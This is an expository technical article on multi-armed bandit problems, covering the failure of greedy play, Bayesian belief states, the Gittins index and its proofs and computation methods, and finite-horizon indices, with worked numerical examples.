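# Exploration rules for multi-armed bandits: the Gittins index, upper confidence bounds and limited lookahead

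## The bandit problem and what counts as doing well

A multi-armed bandit is the problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. Each choice yields a random reward, which is also evidence about the option chosen. The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so an option is called an arm and one choice of it is called a pull. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) starts with the example of a doctor who has several treatments for the same symptom and doesn't know how well each one works. She wants to cure as many patients as she can, which means giving the best treatment as often as possible, but she can only find out which treatment is best by giving some patients the others. A company that tests versions of its website on live visitors faces much the same problem.

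The two main rules in the theory are the Gittins index and the upper confidence bound (UCB). An arm's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per pull that makes a player indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the arm first, with the option to switch to the payment later. An arm's UCB is its estimated mean plus a bonus for uncertainty, large enough that the true mean rarely exceeds the sum. Under either rule, the player computes one number per arm and pulls the arm with the highest. Researchers rightly call both rules optimal, but each is optimal for a different goal.

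*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the first statement of the problem to 1933, when Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, posed it for two treatments with a prior distribution over their success rates. Robbins, apparently unaware of Thompson, posed it again without a prior in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), and saw it as a simplified form of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". Bradt, Johnson and Karlin introduced the term "two-armed bandit" in 1956. In the same year Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming, studied a version with one known arm, one unknown arm and discounted rewards. Progress was slow, and the statistician Peter Whittle later recalled that the problem had so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over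 Germany, as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

### Why pulling the best-looking arm can fail

A player chooses among K arms. Each pull of arm i gives a random reward with a fixed mean μᵢ that the player does not know. The arms are independent, so a reward from one gives no information about another. The player makes n pulls in total, where n is called the horizon. Most of the examples here use success/failure arms, where the reward is 1 with probability μᵢ and 0 otherwise. The highest mean is μ*, and the gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, the expected reward the player gives up by pulling arm i once instead of the best arm.

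The obvious rule is to pull each arm once, then always pull the arm with the highest average reward so far. Computer scientists call this greedy and statisticians call it myopic. An index policy is a rule that scores each arm from that arm's own data (and perhaps the time) and pulls the arm with the highest score. The greedy rule is the simplest example, with the average as the score.

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show how the greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the highest average so far, can fail with two success/failure arms whose means are 0.9 and 0.1. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good arm fails on its first pull and the bad arm succeeds. The good arm's average is then 0. The bad arm's average falls towards 0.1 but can never reach 0, because it includes one success, so the player never returns to the good arm. Every later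 pull loses 0.8 in expected reward. Over 10,000 pulls, one run in a hundred loses about 8,000. These runs alone add about 80 to the average loss, and doubling the horizon doubles that figure.

The trap arises because the player learns about an arm only by pulling it. If they overestimate an arm, they pull it and the new rewards bring the estimate down, but if they underestimate it, they stop pulling it and the estimate stays wrong.

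The example depends on one unlucky first pull. For a long time the general argument was hardly stronger, because it relied on the good arm failing in every trial pull, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the number of trial pulls grows. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved a much stronger result. With two success/failure arms, greedy play sends all but a few pulls to the worse arm with a probability that scales with the gap Δ, essentially without the exponential factor. According to them, nobody had published a general result like this, although the field had believed it for decades. Extra trial pulls protect a player when the gap is as wide as 0.8, but help much less when the arms are too close for a handful of pulls to separate.

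Greedy play can still do well, however. Jedor and colleagues simulated arms with normally distributed rewards and means spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that greedy beats UCB when there are many arms and the horizon is short. Some arm close to the best is then likely to look good early, and a player who settles on it loses little. Greedy play can even be exactly optimal. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin considered a player who knows the success rates of two arms but not which arm has which, and proved that if the rates sum to 1, pulling the arm with the higher expected reward is optimal under any prior. A success on one arm is then exactly as informative as a failure on the other, so the player learns nothing extra by pulling the arm with the lower expected reward.

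### Beliefs as counts

In most problems, a player learns more from some arms than from others, and weighing that information against the reward given up to get it requires a way to describe what the player doesn't yet know. A Bayesian player puts a probability distribution on each unknown mean and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. For success/failure arms, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)·(1−θ)^(b−1) on the interval from 0 to 1, and its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every success rate as equally plausible. A success turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a+1, b), and a failure turns it into Beta(a, b+1). A player who starts from the uniform prior and sees seven successes and three failures therefore holds the belief Beta(8, 4), with mean 2/3.

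The two parameters of a Beta belief record how much evidence there is about an arm as well as its estimated mean. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both have mean 0.5, but one further success moves the first mean to 0.6 and the second only to 0.501. A greedy player ignores this difference, even when it uses the Bayesian mean instead of the raw average. The failure result of Banihashem and colleagues also covers players with independent Beta beliefs who always pull the arm with the highest posterior mean. Jacko calculated the exact performance of both greedy rules for four pairs of arms, each with a gap of 0.2, at horizons of up to 2,400 pulls. The expected loss under both rules grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

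*Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) notes that a further pull leaves an arm's posterior mean unchanged on average. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, the mean starts at 1/2, and a success raises it to 2/3 while a failure lowers it to 1/3. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the expected mean after the pull is still 1/2. A player therefore cannot expect trying an arm to make it look better, and the information from a pull is valuable only because the player can act differently depending on the result.

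### Planning over beliefs

The belief state is the collection of current distributions, one per arm. With Beta beliefs, it is a list of 2K counts, s = (a₁, b₁, …, a_K, b_K). When the player plans over belief states, the unknown true means no longer appear in the problem. From state s, a pull of arm i succeeds with probability pᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ+bᵢ), and the player knows which belief state follows a success and which follows a failure. The bandit is now a Markov decision process, a planning problem with states, actions and known probabilities of moving between states.

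In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) gave a general formulation in which the state includes the decision-maker's information as well as the physical condition of the system. They then looked for cases where a few numbers can represent a whole distribution. In their example, a controller faces a random disturbance of unknown probability. Given the prior, two integers summarize everything the controller has learned about that probability.

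The value function Vₘ(s) is the expected total reward from belief state s with m pulls left, under optimal play. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Vₘ(s) = maxᵢ { pᵢ + pᵢ·Vₘ₋₁(s with aᵢ+1) + (1−pᵢ)·Vₘ₋₁(s with bᵢ+1) }, with V₀(s) = 0.

The first term in the braces is what the pull earns now, and the other two are what the player can expect afterwards, having learned the result. The player can solve the equation backwards, starting from the states with no pulls left, where the value is 0, then computing every state with one pull left, then two, and so on. The policy that picks the maximising arm in every state is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward under the prior. The equation has no separate exploration bonus because the future terms already include the value of learning. The obstacle is the number of belief states, which grows on the order of n^(2K) according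 to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

In a small example of the equation, one arm gives a known reward of 0.55 per pull. The other is a success/failure arm with a uniform prior on its success probability, so its prior mean is 0.5.

With one pull left, the known arm is better, 0.55 against 0.5, and nothing the player might learn can matter.

Suppose the player has two pulls left and tries the unknown arm first. That pull earns 0.5 in expectation. If it succeeds, which happens half the time, the player's belief becomes Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3, and the player stays with the arm. If it fails, the mean drops to 1/3, and the player switches to the known arm for 0.55. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5·(2/3) + 0.5·0.55 = 1.108. A player who starts with the known arm learns nothing from it, so they choose it again and collect 1.10 in total. Trying the unknown arm first is therefore better by about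 0.008, even though its expected reward on a single pull is lower.

With three pulls left, the advantage is no longer marginal. Starting with the unknown arm is worth 1.725, while taking the known arm three times is worth 1.65. The effect also appears in the break-even payoff, the known arm's payoff at which the player would stop trying the unknown one. It is 0.5 with one pull left, 5/9 (about 0.556) with two and 13/22 (about 0.591) with three. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) recounts that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved that this break-even payoff determines the optimal strategy when one of two arms is known. The player pulls the unknown arm as long as its break-even payoff exceeds the known arm's payoff, then switches for good.

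### Three objectives

The calculation above maximises the expected sum of rewards over a fixed horizon. Two other goals are also common and can call for different behaviour.

A player with discounted rewards multiplies each reward by a further factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay, and usually plays forever. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of X₁ + γX₂ + γ²X₃ + …, where Xₜ is the reward from pull t. An arm that gives a reward of 1 on every pull is worth 1/(1−γ) in total, so 1/(1−γ) acts as an effective horizon, which is 20 pulls for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In the Bellman equation, γ multiplies the two future terms, and the number of pulls left drops out because it is always infinite. Discounting can reverse the decision even in the two-pull example. With γ = 0.8, the unknown arm is worth 0.987 and the known arm 0.99, and the known arm is better for any γ below 6/7.

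Regret takes the true means as fixed and involves no prior. It is the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time:

R(n) = n·μ* − E[X₁ + … + Xₙ] = Σᵢ Δᵢ·E[Nᵢ(n)],

where Nᵢ(n) is the number of times the player pulls arm i. The second form, which Kaufmann and Garivier use as the starting point for their analysis, reduces the whole question to how often the player pulls each inferior arm. In the two-pull example, let the unknown arm's true mean be 0.9. A player who takes the known arm twice has regret 0.70, and one who tries the unknown arm first and leaves it after a failure has regret 0.035. If the true mean is 0.3, the figures are 0 and 0.325. Neither policy wins for every value of the mean, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to look at the worst case, or at growth with n, or at an average. Bayesian regret is the average over a prior. Under the uniform prior it comes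 to 0.2025 for the cautious player and 0.194 for the curious one. The difference is the same 0.008 as before, and it has to be: the average reward of a player who knows the best arm does not depend on the policy, so minimising Bayesian regret and maximising expected total reward are one task.

Jacko sorts the classical theory into three schools, which match these goals fairly well. Berry's school, from 1972, uses a finite horizon, and Gittins' school, from 1974, uses discounted rewards over an infinite one. Robbins' school, which Jacko dates to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins, considers the average reward per pull as the number of pulls goes to infinity. It first requires complete learning, meaning that a player with unlimited pulls identifies the best arm with probability 1, and only then considers how much reward the player loses along the way. In the other two schools, the player trades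 off learning against earning, and the right balance depends on n or γ.

A rule that is perfect for discounted rewards can therefore have bad regret. The earlier example, with an arm that gives 0.55 and an unknown arm with a uniform prior, shows this when γ = 0.95 and there is no end date. After four straight failures on the unknown arm, the belief about its mean is Beta(1, 5). Trying it again lowers the expected immediate reward by about 0.38. The chance that its true mean exceeds 0.55 is under 2%, and that chance is worth less than 0.17 even with the whole discounted future to exploit it. So the optimal player has switched to the known arm by then, if not sooner, and never returns because pulling the known arm reveals nothing new. If the unknown arm's true mean is 0.7, this happens with probability at least 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, and each later pull loses 0.15 on average, so the expected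 regret grows in proportion to n. The rule is still optimal for discounted rewards because losses far in the future count for almost nothing.

A rule can also fail by switching between arms forever instead of locking in to one. Robbins first considered staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails. With means of 0.9 and 0.1, this rule gives a tenth of all pulls to the worse arm, however long play continues. At worst it loses 17.2 cents per one-dollar toss, compared with 50 cents for picking a coin at random and sticking to it. He then gave a rule whose average loss vanishes for any two arms with finite means. The player reserves a sparse, endless list of pulls for each arm, such as 1, 10, 100, … and 2, 20, 200, …, and plays greedily the rest of the time. But if the second arm fails on pulls 2 and 20 while the first has had a success, the second isn't tried again until pull 200,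 so the guarantee doesn't help a player who has only 150 pulls.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses that the choice of rule is separate from the choice of performance criterion, so one can compute a policy from a prior and still judge it by its regret at fixed means. But the criterion strongly affects how hard it is to find an exactly optimal policy. With several unknown arms, solving the Bellman equation generally means treating all of them together. The main exception is discounted reward over an infinite horizon, for which Gittins proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is an index policy, which scores each arm separately.

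## The Gittins index

The break-even payoffs in the earlier example, 5/9 with two pulls left and 13/22 with three, depend on how many pulls remain. When rewards are discounted and play never ends, the number of remaining pulls is always infinite, so the break-even payoff, which is the Gittins index, depends only on γ and on what the player believes about the arm.

### Three definitions of one number

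Let r(x) be the expected reward from the next pull of a single arm in state x, and assume the player knows the probability of each possible next state. For a success/failure arm, the state is the pair of Beta counts (a, b), and r(x) = a/(a+b).

Suppose the player can also pull a known arm that pays λ every time. As in the earlier example, a player who chooses the known arm once will choose it forever. Whittle therefore replaced the known arm with retirement: the player may stop at any time and collect a lump sum M = λ/(1−γ), which is what λ per pull is worth in total. The value of the arm with this option satisfies

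V(x) = max{ M, r(x) + γ·E[V(x′)] },

where x′ is the state after the pull. Raising λ by δ makes immediate retirement better by δ/(1−γ). It makes pulling first and perhaps retiring later better by at most γδ/(1−γ). Retirement therefore gains on the arm steadily as λ rises, and the two are equally good at exactly one value of λ. That value is the index.

In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Richard Weber of Cambridge replaces the known arm with a charge λ for each pull, and lets the player quit at any time without penalty. The fair charge is the highest λ at which the player is willing to pull at least once.

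Gittins' theorem usually appears with a ratio, which requires the notion of a stopping rule. A stopping rule τ is a plan for when to quit the arm that depends only on what the player has seen so far. Weber illustrates the restriction with David Kendall's recipe for perfect toast, which is to wait until it starts to smoke, "then 7 seconds less". No cook can follow that. For each stopping rule that includes at least one pull, divide the expected discounted reward before stopping by the expected discounted number of pulls. The index is the highest ratio that any rule achieves:

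G(x) = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[r(x₀) + γ·r(x₁) + … + γ^(τ−1)·r(x_(τ−1))] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)], with x₀ = x.

A little algebra shows that all three definitions give the same number. A player who pulls the arm until τ and then takes λ forever collects the arm's rewards plus λ·E[γ^τ]/(1−γ). A player who takes λ from the start collects λ/(1−γ). Since 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) equals (1−γ^τ)/(1−γ), the first total exceeds the second by

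E[(r(x₀)−λ) + γ·(r(x₁)−λ) + … + γ^(τ−1)·(r(x_(τ−1))−λ)].

This is also the expected profit of a player who pays λ per pull and quits at τ, so the break-even payment equals the fair charge. For a given τ, the profit is at least 0 exactly when λ is no higher than the ratio for that τ, so the highest acceptable λ is the highest ratio.

### An arm that pays every time or never

Suppose an arm pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, each with probability 1/2, and let γ = 0.9. One pull shows which. If the arm pays 1, the player stays with it and collects a discounted total of 10. If it pays 0, the player switches at the next step to the known arm, which pays λ per pull, and collects 0.9 × 10λ = 9λ. Trying the arm is therefore worth 5 + 4.5λ on average, while playing only the known arm is worth 10λ. The two are equal at λ = 5/5.5, so the arm's index is about 0.909, compared with its mean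 of 0.5.

The index is high for an arm with an even chance of being worthless because the player learns from the first pull whether to keep using it. If the alternative is a known arm that pays 0.8, trying the unknown arm first earns an expected 5 + 4.5 × 0.8 = 8.6, while playing only the known arm earns 8.0. The trial lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.3, but it gives the player an even chance of earning an extra 0.2 on every later pull, which is worth 0.9.

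The other two definitions give the same answer. At a charge of 0.909, the first pull loses 0.409 on average. If the arm turns out to be good, each later pull makes a profit of 0.091, for a total of 0.818 after discounting. The arm is good half the time, so the expected later profit is 0.409, which exactly offsets the first loss. For the ratio, the best stopping rule is to quit if the first pull pays nothing and otherwise never to quit. The expected discounted reward is then 5 and the expected discounted number of pulls is 5.5, which gives a ratio of 0.909. A rule that ignores the result, such as always quitting after one pull or never quitting, only achieves the mean of 0.5, so the entire excess over the mean comes from being able to quit selectively.

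For other discount factors the index of this arm is 1/(2−γ), which is 0.667 at γ = 0.5 and 0.990 at γ = 0.99.

### Indices for success/failure arms

Most arms reveal their quality more slowly. Under a uniform prior on the success probability, the mean is again 0.5, but the index is 0.703 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.87 at γ = 0.99. Weber gives these indices for Beta(a, b) beliefs at γ = 0.9:

| | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 | a = 5 | a = 6 |
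|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.7029 | 0.8001 | 0.8452 | 0.8723 | 0.8905 | 0.9039 |
| b = 2 | 0.5001 | 0.6346 | 0.7072 | 0.7539 | 0.7869 | 0.8115 |
| b = 3 | 0.3796 | 0.5163 | 0.6010 | 0.6579 | 0.6996 | 0.7318 |

An arm with belief Beta(2, 3) has mean 0.40 and index 0.5163. An arm with belief Beta(6, 7) has a higher mean, 0.46, but a slightly lower index, 0.5156. The optimal player pulls the first arm, despite its lower mean, because they know less about it.

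*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) splits the index into the expected immediate reward and a remainder called the learning component. For beliefs with mean 0.5 at γ = 0.9, the learning component, by Weber's figures, is 0.203 for Beta(1, 1), 0.101 for Beta(3, 3) and 0.045 for Beta(8, 8). The arm that gives a reward either every time or never has the same mean but a learning component of 0.409, because one pull reveals which kind it is.

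The table also shows how many failures a player should tolerate. Suppose a player starts from the uniform prior and pays the fair charge of 0.7029 per pull. They should quit as soon as the index drops below the charge. A failure on the first pull lowers the index to 0.5001, and a success followed by a failure leaves it at 0.6346, so they should quit in either case. After two successes and a failure, the index is 0.7072, so they should continue. They should continue after a second failure only if they have had at least five successes. A simpler rule, quitting at the first failure whenever it comes, achieves a ratio of 0.677 at γ = 0.9 and 0.793 at γ = 0.99. The ratio achieved by any stopping rule is a lower bound on the index, and the bound from this rule is much looser at γ = 0.99, where future rewards count for more.

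Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, collect several general facts about these indices. A success always raises the index and a failure always lowers it, so a player who has just had a success should stay with the same arm. The index never falls as γ rises. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches a simple rule of pulling the arm with the fewest failures and breaking ties in favour of the most successes. At γ = 0.9, two successes make up for one failure, since an arm with that record has an index of 0.7072, compared with 0.7029 for an untried arm. Any fixed number of successes is too few to make up for a failure once γ is close enough to 1.

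### The theorem and its assumptions

Gittins and Jones presented the result at a statisticians' meeting in Budapest in 1972. A player who always pulls an arm with the highest Gittins index achieves the highest possible expected total discounted reward, provided that these conditions hold:

- The player pulls one arm at each step and gets a reward from that arm only.
- Arms that the player doesn't pull are frozen. Their states stay the same and they yield nothing.
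- The arms are independent, so what happens on one arm has no bearing on the probabilities for another.
- The pulled arm moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and the player knows these probabilities. For a Bayesian player, this means having a prior for each arm and updating it exactly.
- A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times its size, with the same γ below 1 throughout and no final pull.
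- The discounted rewards of each arm, taken as absolute values, have a finite expected sum. Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, state the condition in this form. Bounded rewards always satisfy it.

The player can break ties in any way.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives a somewhat more general, modern statement of the result. The player chooses which of several independent Markov chains to advance, where a Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The whole problem ends when any one chain does. γ can equal 1 as long as every chain is certain to reach an end state and its rewards up to that point have a finite expected absolute sum. Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks a chain with the highest index. The framework also covers problems that don't look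 like bandits, such as scheduling several jobs of known length on one machine. A job's index is then minus its remaining processing time, so the index policy serves the shortest job first.

Other fields also use the break-even comparison for problems the theorem doesn't cover. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, apply it to a trader who sees independent offers one at a time and must accept or reject each. The trader accepts any offer above a threshold equal to the average profit per unit of time under the best rule. The offers all come from one known distribution, so there is no trade-off between learning and earning.

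The theorem surprised people. Whittle told of an eminent colleague who, when asked what he would say if someone had solved the multi-armed bandit problem, answered that it "is not of such a nature that it *can* be solved". Russo (2023), in *Bandit processes and the Gittins Index Theorem*, explains that independence alone doesn't make the result obvious, because pulling one arm still means giving up the chance to pull any other at that step. The ranking of the arms doesn't depend on how good the alternatives are, although the player's total reward does, and one might expect the value of trying an uncertain arm to depend on them too.

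In lecture slides, Kleinberg (2017) connects the theorem to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle from the theory of choice. For bandits, it means that if arm 1 is the right choice from some set, it is still the right choice after another arm is removed. Suppose this holds, the two highest indices in a set of arms are 0.8 and 0.7, and we add a known arm that pays 0.75. The arm with index 0.8 is better than the known arm, and the known arm is better than each of the others, so the best choice from the enlarged set is the arm with index 0.8. By the principle, it is still the best choice when we remove the known arm. This argument would prove the theorem in a few lines if the principle could be proved first, but Kleinberg notes that nobody has found a direct proof of the principle.

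### Weber's proof

Weber's proof in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992) uses the fair charge. In the proof, a casino charges the player for every pull, starting each arm at the fair charge for its initial state. Whenever an arm's index falls below its charge, the casino lowers the charge to the new index, so that the player is again just willing to continue. When the index rises, the charge does not change. An arm's prevailing charge is thus the lowest index the arm has had so far, and it never increases.

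Singla (2022), in *Gittins' Index Theorem*, gives an example of an arm whose rewards are known in advance: 1, 10, 1, 1, and then 0 forever, with γ = 1/2. The fair charge at the start is 4, because two pulls at that charge yield (1−4) + ½·(10−4) = 0 and no other stopping point does better. The fair charges in the following states are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so the prevailing charges are 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0. The discounted rewards add up to 1 + 5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 6.375, and so do the discounted prevailing charges, 4 + 2 + 0.25 + 0.125.

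**No player can expect to profit from a single arm.** A phase is the period between two reductions of the charge. Throughout a phase, the player pays the fair charge for the state in which the phase began. By the definition of a fair charge, no stopping rule gives an expected profit from that state, and a player who continues to the end of the phase breaks even on average. A player who quits mid-phase, while the index is above the charge, gives up pulls that had become profitable and makes a loss on average. In Singla's example, a player who quits after the first pull has lost 3.

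The theorem's conditions first matter when a player with several arms leaves one mid-phase and returns to it later. Because unpulled arms are frozen, the player finds the arm in the same state and at the same charge. Because discounting is geometric, a pause of k steps multiplies everything the arm yields afterwards by γ^k. On average, this is equivalent to quitting for good with probability 1−γ^k and otherwise carrying on without a pause. Because the arms are independent, anything the player sees elsewhere during the pause gives no more information about this arm than a coin toss would. Any pattern of pauses is therefore equivalent to a randomised stopping rule, and no stopping rule makes a profit. With a pause of one step after the first pull, Singla's arm yields −3 + ¼·6 = −1.5 instead of 0.

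Summing over the arms shows that, for every policy, the expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted sum of the charges paid.

**The highest charge should come first.** Each arm's results on its first pull, second pull and so on can be fixed in advance, because freezing and independence give its next result the same distribution whenever the player pulls it. Each arm then has a fixed sequence of prevailing charges that never rises, and a policy only chooses how to merge the sequences. In Weber's example, one arm has charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3, … and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, …. Discounting gives more weight to earlier payments, so the merged sequence with the largest discounted sum is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, …. Pulling the first arm once between the 20 and the 15 would swap the 15 with a 10 and reduce the sum by 5·(γ−γ²), or 0.45 at γ = 0.9. Always pulling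 the arm with the highest prevailing charge produces the decreasing order, and hence the largest sum, whatever the arms' results.

**The Gittins policy pays the most and still breaks even.** When this policy begins a phase on an arm, that arm has the highest index. Until the phase ends, the arm's index stays at or above its starting level, and the other arms' indices don't change because those arms aren't being pulled. So the policy stays with the arm to the end of the phase. If two arms are tied, it may switch earlier, but only when the index equals the charge, and switching then loses nothing. The policy never abandons an arm at a loss, so its expected reward equals the charges it pays. It also always pulls the arm with the highest prevailing charge, so no policy pays more. Any other policy earns at most what it pays, which is at most what the Gittins policy pays and earns, so the Gittins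 policy is optimal.

Russo calls Weber's argument beautiful, but thinks a reader needs a lot of sophistication to be completely confident that it is rigorous. The phases and pauses are the delicate part. Singla's notes treat them as separate lemmas and are easier to check.

### Other proofs

Gittins' original proof was an interchange argument, which compares policies that pull the same arms in a different order. Many other proofs followed. Weber lists about twenty, and Frostig and Weiss (2016) work through four of them in *Four proofs of Gittins' multiarmed bandit theorem*.

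In his 1980 proof, Whittle wrote a formula for the joint value function of all the arms in terms of the one-arm retirement values, then verified that it solves the joint Bellman equation. Scully and Terenin give a version of the formula that is easy to use. They replace discounting with a probability of 1−γ that the game ends after each pull, which leaves all expected totals unchanged. Each arm is then assigned a random number, the lowest index it would reach if the player pulled only that arm until the game ended. The optimal expected total is the expected value of the largest of these numbers, divided by 1−γ.

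We can check the formula on two of the arms that pay every time or never, with γ = 0.9 and no known arm. An arm's lowest index is 0.909 if the arm is good or the game ends straight after the first pull, which has probability 0.55. Otherwise it is 0. The larger of the two arms' lowest indices is 0.909 with probability 1 − 0.45² = 0.7975, so the formula gives 10 × 0.909 × 0.7975 = 7.25. A direct calculation gives the same value. The first arm is worth 5 on average, and half the time the player moves on to the second, which adds ½ × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

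The optimal total is 5 with one such arm, 7.25 with two and 8.26 with three, so each further arm adds less than the one before. Weber's 1992 paper proves that, for any collection of arms, an extra arm raises the optimal total by no more than it would if some of the other arms were removed.

In *A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem*, Tsitsiklis (1994) proves the theorem for arms with finitely many states by induction on the number of states, without using charges or a formula for the value. An arm in the state with the highest index takes priority over all others, so he can absorb that state into the others, leaving a smaller problem of the same kind. Scully and Terenin consider such proofs elegant and elementary but hard to extend to arms with infinitely many states, such as those with Beta beliefs. Whittle's approach extends to such cases much more easily because it works essentially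 wherever dynamic programming does.

### What the theorem saves

With K arms that have m states each, the joint Bellman equation covers m^K combinations of states. Ten arms with 100 states each have 10²⁰ combinations. The theorem replaces this joint problem with ten separate stopping problems of 100 states each. An eleventh arm then adds one more stopping problem instead of multiplying the number of combinations by 100.

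Success/failure arms need even less computation. Their index depends only on a, b and γ, so one table works for every arm. A table for all whole-number Beta beliefs with a + b up to 200 has 19,900 entries, while the joint problem for ten arms with those beliefs has about 10⁴³ states. With the table, each decision takes one lookup per arm.

### Computing the index

The most direct method follows the definition. Guess a payment λ and solve the retirement problem for the arm by backward induction. With p = a/(a+b), the equation is

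V(a, b) = max{ λ/(1−γ), p + γ·p·V(a+1, b) + γ·(1−p)·V(a, b+1) }.

The index is above λ if pulling is better than retiring in the state of interest, and below λ if retiring is better. The comparison is then repeated with λ set to the midpoint of the remaining interval. Twenty rounds of this bisection determine the index to within a millionth.

There are infinitely many belief states, so the calculation has to stop after some number of pulls N. Later rewards are worth at most γ^N/(1−γ) today, which is less than 0.001 once N reaches 88 for γ = 0.9, or 1,146 for γ = 0.99. An error of this size in the value of pulling changes the index by at most the same amount, because raising λ by δ narrows the gap between the values of pulling and retiring by at least δ. Each round of bisection covers about N²/2 belief states, or about 4,000 for γ = 0.9 and 660,000 for γ = 0.99.

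Gittins reorganised the computation to produce a whole table of indices at once. For a fixed payment λ, one backward induction determines whether each state's index is above or below λ. Repeating this over a fine grid of payments brackets every index. Chakravorty and Mahajan report that Gittins's published tables are accurate to four decimal places for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99.

Katehakis and Veinott found a way to avoid guessing λ. At the break-even point, the retirement sum is worth exactly as much as the arm in its current state s. The player would therefore be just as happy with the right to put the arm back into state s as with the right to retire. This turns the calculation into a single dynamic program in which the player, in any state x, either continues from x or restarts from s:

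v(x) = max{ r(s) + γ·E[v(next state from s)], r(x) + γ·E[v(next state from x)] }.

The index of s is (1−γ)·v(s). For the arm that pays every time or never, a player who draws a bad arm restarts with a fresh one, so v(s) = 5 + ½ × 0.9 × v(s). This gives v(s) = 9.09 and the familiar index of 0.909. The method requires a new dynamic program for every state s, so it is best for a player who wants the indices of only a few current states.

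For arms with finitely many states, Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc compute the indices from highest to lowest. The state with the highest immediate reward has an index equal to that reward, because no stopping rule can achieve a higher average. For the state with the next highest index, the optimal stopping rule is to play the arm once and then continue only while it is in a state that already has an index. The method computes the ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time under this rule for each remaining state. The state with the highest ratio gets that ratio as its index, and the method repeats these steps until every state has an index.

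Chakravorty and Mahajan work through an arm with four states, which have rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4, at γ = 0.75. The state with reward 30 has index 30. The state with reward 16 moves to that state with probability 0.8, so its ratio is (16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30)/(1 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 21.25. The state with reward 19 moves there with probability only 0.1, so its ratio is 19.77. The state with reward 4 never moves there directly, so its ratio is 4. The state with reward 16 therefore has the second-highest index, even though the state with reward 19 has a higher immediate reward. Two more rounds of the calculation give indices of 20.37 for the state with reward 19 and 13.24 for the state with reward 4.

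Each round requires solving two systems of linear equations, and the total for m states is about m⁴/3 arithmetic operations. Sonin's state-elimination method finds the indices in the same order but updates the equations from the previous round instead of solving new ones, which reduces the total to about 2m³/3. For 1,000 states, that is roughly 670 million operations instead of 330 billion. According to Scully and Terenin, the fastest current algorithm, by Gast and colleagues, takes less than cubic time.

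A player with several arms may not need all the indices. If the lowest index of one arm is above the current index of every other arm, the player will stay with that arm forever. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum therefore compute the indices of all the arms in parallel, always working on the arm whose most recently computed index is the highest, and stop once they reach the last state of some arm. In Chakravorty and Mahajan's example with three arms of four states each, this takes nine indices instead of twelve.

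All these methods require explicit transition probabilities, and most also require a finite or countable set of states. In a clinical trial that measures blood pressure or survival time, the player may have neither. Baas and colleagues estimate the index by simulation for such cases. They cap the horizon and the range of rewards, then use simulated futures to estimate the profit a player could make at a given charge by stopping optimally. They repeatedly adjust the charge towards the value at which that profit is zero. They also prove error bounds for a finite number of simulations, so the method gives a confidence interval for the index.

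## Where the index stops being optimal

Scully and Terenin quote Lattimore, who calls the problems covered by Gittins' theorem the "miraculous case". The index rule can pick the wrong arm if the player has a fixed number of pulls, if switching costs money, or if arms change on their own or give information about each other. Even when all the theorem's conditions hold, the optimal player may end up playing the wrong arm forever.

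### A fixed number of pulls

For a player with m pulls left and no discounting, the natural substitute for the Gittins index is the finite-horizon index. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, defines it with a game in which the player pays a charge λ for each pull, can pull the arm at most m times, and can quit at any point. The index is the lowest charge at which the player can't expect a profit. As before, it is also a ratio:

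Gₘ(x) = max over 1 ≤ τ ≤ m of E[X₁ + … + X_τ] / E[τ],

where x is the belief about the arm, Xₜ is its reward on pull t and τ is a stopping rule.

With a uniform prior and two pulls left, the best plan is to pull once and continue only after a success, which raises the mean to 2/3. The expected profit is (1/2 − λ) + ½·(2/3 − λ), which is zero at λ = 5/9, the break-even payoff from the earlier example. With one pull left, the index is 1/2. An arm's index therefore falls as the end approaches, even if the player never pulls that arm.

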